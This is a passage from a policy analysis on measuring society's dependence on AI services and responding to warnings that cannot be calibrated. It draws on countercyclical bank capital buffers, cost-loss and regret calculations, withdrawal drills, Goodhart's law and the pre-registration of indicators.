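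Firm B, the insurer that closed its contact centre, is answering every customer as usual within minutes of its AI assistant coming back, and the assistant soon clears the backlog. Firm A, which kept its staff, might need two days to give them time off for the overtime they worked. The more dependent firm recovers faster when recovery is measured from the moment the service returns.

The better measure is how long people take to restore a minimum level of service while the AI is still off. If a hospital's staff took two hours in one drill and nine in a similar drill two years later, the hospital would have good reason to worry, whether or not it was near a tipping point. Firm B would never reach the minimum, and the authority should record that as a failure rather than leave the firm out of the average. Most real outages end too soon to measure this, so much of the data would have to come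 from drills.

Interpreting a longer recovery as critical slowing down would require evidence of a tipping point, and dependence might instead grow steadily without one. A feedback loop could produce a tipping point if people who use AI more practise less, get worse at unaided work, and then rely on AI even more. Proverbio and colleagues looked for loops of this kind in their first check on whether bee health could change abruptly, but such a loop does not guarantee an abrupt change. The theory also assumes that conditions change slowly relative to the system's recovery time. If a firm doubles its use of AI between one outage and the next, its recovery times are effectively measurements of two different systems.

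### Which substitutes deserve the most weight

The most useful substitutes are those in which an indicator could turn out to be wrong about real harm. By that standard, actual AI outages come first, even though they have been short. The order of the rest is a judgement:

| Rank | Substitute | Result that would count against an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Borrowed crises | Organisations it rated as safe lost as much output as the others |
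| 2 | Precursor analysis | It looked normal where the remaining defences were weakest |
| 3 | Recovery time without AI | Organisations it rated as safe took as long as the others to restore service |
| 4 | Scored forecasts | Forecasters who saw it did no better than those who didn't |
| 5 | Simulated crises | It failed even in a model built to suit it |
| 6 | Variance and autocorrelation | They rose as often in organisations that coped as in those that failed |

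Borrowed crises rank above precursor analysis because they include large losses that happened, whereas a precursor's probability comes from a model. Precursor analysis does concern AI itself, however, and it can detect a missing backup before anyone needs it. Recovery times come third. Drills can measure them but leave out much of the strain of a real crisis. Simulations rank above variance and autocorrelation because they can rule out bad indicators with little effort, while variance and autocorrelation have usually done poorly outside controlled experiments.

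An indicator that passed the first three tests would deserve much more trust than one that passed only the last three. But none of the six tests can establish the false-alarm rate for a national crisis of AI dependence, because that requires knowing which high readings would not have been followed by a crisis.

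## What should be done with a warning that cannot be calibrated?

Banking officials set the capital buffer by judgement rather than automatically from the credit-to-GDP gap, even though economists have tested the gap on decades of crises. Regulators call this approach guided discretion.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects officials to check the gap against other evidence, such as asset prices and surveys of lending conditions, and to explain publicly what information they used and how it affected their decision. An official who overrides a high gap therefore has to give reasons that others can dispute.

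European officials have used this discretion freely. Döme and Sigmund (2025) studied buffer decisions in the EU, Norway and Iceland from late 2014 to the end of 2023 in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*. Neither the gap nor the other variables that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends explained the decisions. The most important factor was whether a country had chosen to keep a buffer in normal times.

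Döme and Sigmund also estimate that following the Basel formula before 2008 would have given European banks about €289 billion of extra capital. Governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions. But extra capital in one country's banks would not have covered losses in another's, and the formula would have suggested no buffer for lending in Germany, where credit was below trend.

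An authority watching AI dependence would need even more judgement, because it would have to use judgement to set the threshold itself. It could also take some precautions that don't depend on a warning.

### Buffers that don't wait for a warning

Many countries now require banks to hold extra capital even when risks are neither low nor high. Officials can add to this buffer during a lending boom and release it when trouble comes. In *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024), the Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had or were introducing such a policy. Their standard rates ranged from 0.5 to 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The Philippines adopted the approach in May 2026, according to the Inquirer's *BSP to finally enforce tighter capital buffer rules on banks* (2026).

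One reason for the change is that warnings can come late or not at all. The ECB/ESRB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025) surveyed 30 European countries, and 17 cited uncertainty about when risks are building up. Denmark changed its policy in 2017 partly because credit indicators rose so late that it might not have had time to build a buffer. It also wanted to reduce "inaction bias", officials' tendency to put off decisions.

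No credit indicator could have predicted the Covid-19 pandemic, and most EU countries had little or no countercyclical buffer to release when it began. Relief measures freed €140 billion of bank capital in the euro area, but only €12 billion of that came from these buffers. Britain, the first country to adopt a standing buffer, had released its buffer after the 2016 vote to leave the EU, a shock that the Bank of England also could not have anticipated from lending data.

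Some countries object to the standing buffer, often because they prefer another tool for the same purpose. Italy, for example, uses a separate capital requirement to prepare for shocks unrelated to lending. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022) supports standing buffers but leaves the choice to each country.

Countries with standing buffers still use indicators. The Czech Republic's standard rate is 1 per cent, but its central bank has raised the actual rate above that. RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* reports that the latest increase, a quarter of a percentage point, followed strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices.

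For AI, the equivalent would be a minimum fallback capacity that essential services keep whatever the indicators show. An authority could base the minimum on need instead of a forecast. If 3,000 of an emergency service's 10,000 daily calls involve life-threatening emergencies, the service might have to keep enough trained staff to answer 3,000 calls a day without AI.

Choosing the right amount is difficult even in banking. Bank of England analysis, which the Basel Committee cites, suggests that in 2007 British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The Basel formula stops at 2.5 per cent, so even a correct warning would have led to too small a response.

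### Comparing the cost with the loss

Fallback staff cost money every year, whether or not a crisis comes. The cost-loss rule gives the probability of a crisis above which they are worth paying for. Let $C$ be the cost of a precaution, $L$ the loss in a crisis, $a$ the share of that loss that the precaution averts, and $p$ the probability of a crisis while the precaution is in place. The expected cost is $pL$ without the precaution and $C+p(1-a)L$ with it. The precaution is worthwhile if

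$$p>\frac{C}{aL}$$

Suppose that keeping fallback staff for a year costs 1 unit, a crisis would cost 50, and the staff would avert 40 per cent of that loss, or 20. The authority should then pay for them if the probability of a crisis that year is above 1/20, or 5 per cent.

This rule can work even when experts disagree about the probability. If their estimates range from 6 to 60 per cent, all of them are above the threshold for acting. If the estimates range from 0 to 20 per cent, some are below the threshold and others above it, so the rule gives no answer.

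One way to choose is to pick the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option at the same probability.

| | Expected cost if the probability is 0 | Expected cost if it is 20% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep fallback staff** | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 10 | 3 |

If the probability is zero, keeping the staff wastes 1. If it is 20 per cent, doing nothing loses 3 more than keeping them. Keeping the staff therefore has the smaller maximum regret, 1 rather than 3.

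In this example, the method gives the same answer as applying the cost-loss rule to the midpoint of the range, 10 per cent, even though it seems to avoid choosing a probability. If the highest estimate were 8 per cent instead of 20, the midpoint would be 4 per cent. The greatest regret would then be 1 for keeping the staff and 0.6 for doing nothing, so the method would favour doing nothing. A single expert with an extreme estimate could therefore decide the result. The authority should ask for the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates, and check how well those experts have done on questions that already have answers.

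### When the supposed loss is enormous

Both methods can justify almost any precaution if the supposed loss is large enough. If someone claims that a crisis would cause a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, the threshold in the example falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. Four years without a crisis are far too few to show that the probability is that low, so the same claim could support a ban on AI in hospitals. An opponent could reply, with just as little evidence, that a ban would leave hospitals unable to cope with the next pandemic, and the decision would then depend on which side claimed the larger loss.

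This is a good reason not to base drastic measures on speculative losses, but cheap and reversible steps need much less evidence. Suppose an annual drill costs 0.05 and would avert 5 per cent of a loss of 50, saving 2.5 in a crisis. The drill is worthwhile if the probability of a crisis is above 2 per cent, so the authority doesn't have to assume a loss of 5,000 to justify it. If the danger turns out to be small, the authority can stop the drills, having lost little.

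Raising bank capital requirements also seems to have a fairly low economic cost. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite studies whose median estimates suggest that an increase of one percentage point lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. This low cost makes it easier to defend a standing buffer without knowing exactly how likely a crisis is.

Doing nothing can also be hard to reverse. A hospital that keeps its fallback staff this year can still dismiss them next year, but one that dismisses them now may need years to train replacements. Delay is therefore riskier when skills are about to disappear than when an authority could introduce a new precaution equally well later.

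### Matching the response to the evidence

The authority could start with inexpensive measures and require more as the evidence becomes stronger. One possible scale is:

| Evidence | Response | Reason to ease the response |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible route to serious harm, and a measure related to it | Publish the readings and their margins of error | The measure proves unrelated to how well people cope without AI |
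| High or rising readings, or no data on an essential function | Ask for more data on suppliers, shared data centres and fallback plans | The data show that alternatives exist and work |
| No alternative that anyone has tested | Run a withdrawal drill, in which the organisation works without AI | Staff reach the minimum level of service in repeated drills |
| A failed drill, or serious harm in a real outage | Require a minimum fallback capacity for that function | The function is no longer essential, or a tested substitute can replace the staff |

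Financial authorities are mostly at the first two stages. The FSB (2025) encourages them to improve their monitoring of AI and plans to help align their definitions and indicators.

Evidence from a drill can justify a requirement even if nobody can estimate the probability of a national crisis. If a drill shows that a hospital cannot treat emergency patients without AI, the authority knows that a long outage there would be dangerous. It still has to judge how likely such an outage is, but that is an easier question. The requirement would apply only to the function that failed in the drill.

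The authority shouldn't always wait to complete one stage before starting the next. If the last call centre whose staff can work without AI is due to close next month, a drill next year will be too late. The authority could order a six-month delay and run the drill in that time. It should also be careful about what it publishes, because a list of hospitals that cannot work without AI would help an attacker choose targets. It could publish results for hospitals as a group and give each hospital its own result privately.

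### Goodhart's law

Once a rule depends on an indicator, firms have a reason to improve the reading as cheaply as possible, whether or not this makes them safer. This is one way an indicator can lose its value once officials rely on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose an authority tells firms to stop relying on a single AI supplier. A firm signs a second supplier and gives it half the work, so the firm's Herfindahl-Hirschman index falls from 10,000 to 5,000. But both suppliers run their models in the same data centre, and a failure there would still stop all the firm's AI. The firm may have done this without meaning to cheat, because the cheapest second supplier may have kept its prices low by renting space in the largest data centre. If many firms do the same, concentration among suppliers will appear to fall while the country becomes more dependent on that data centre.

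Firms could also improve their readings by reclassifying essential tasks as non-essential, or by putting their best staff in the team that takes part in drills. An authority can make such tactics less effective in several ways:

- *Test the result.* A drill could turn off everything that runs in one data centre, including both of the firm's suppliers. A contract with a second supplier would not be enough to pass.
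- *Take the definitions out of firms' hands.* Independent assessors could decide which tasks are essential, and choose the teams for drills at random.
- *Keep a separate check.* The authority could track a measure that affects no rule or penalty. If the share of firms with a second supplier rises from 30 to 80 per cent, but the share that keep working in surprise drills stays at 35 per cent, the number of suppliers is no longer a useful guide.
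- *Allow some judgement near the threshold.* Firms would have less reason to aim for a reading just below the limit if inspectors could also consider other evidence.

Judgement has a cost, because it makes decisions less predictable and may allow officials to favour firms they know.

### What to record now

An authority that cannot yet test its indicator can prepare for a fair test later. After a crisis, it would be easy to find some indicator that had been high, or to choose a threshold that fitted what happened. To prevent this, the authority should give a dated record to an outside body, such as the national audit office, before the events it hopes to predict. The record should include:

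- the formula for the indicator and its readings as first published, before any revisions
- the threshold for a warning and the reasons for choosing it
- a definition of the event, including how severe it must be and how soon after a warning it must begin
- every organisation or country covered, including those that received no warning
- predictions, with probabilities where experts can give them
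- the results that would lead the authority to change or abandon the indicator

For example, the authority might measure fallback capacity at 60 hospitals and warn 12 of them. It could predict that, in the next AI outage lasting more than a day, at least six of those 12 would fall below half their normal output, and at most 10 of the other 48 would. If five of the 12 and 20 of the 48 did so, the prediction would be wrong. The rate would be about 42 per cent in both groups, so the warnings would have been useless in that outage.

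The authority should also record what it did after each warning, when, and how much the response cost. If officials overrode the indicator, they should write down their reasons and their own prediction at the time. Researchers could then find out whether the officials' judgement was more accurate than the indicator.

Precautions will still make the indicator harder to test, since a warning that people act on may look like a false alarm. Introducing the precautions in a random order can reduce this problem, and regulators often phase in requirements anyway. The Czech Republic, for instance, planned to reach its standing buffer in four steps over two years. If 60 hospitals with similar readings need fallback staff, but trainers can reach only 20 a year, the authority could draw lots to decide which go first. If an outage occurred in the second year, comparing the trained hospitals with those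 still waiting would show how much the training had helped, and the outcomes at the waiting hospitals would test the original warnings.

The authority will probably want to revise its formula as better data become available. It should keep calculating the old version alongside the new one, so that it can still test its earlier predictions.
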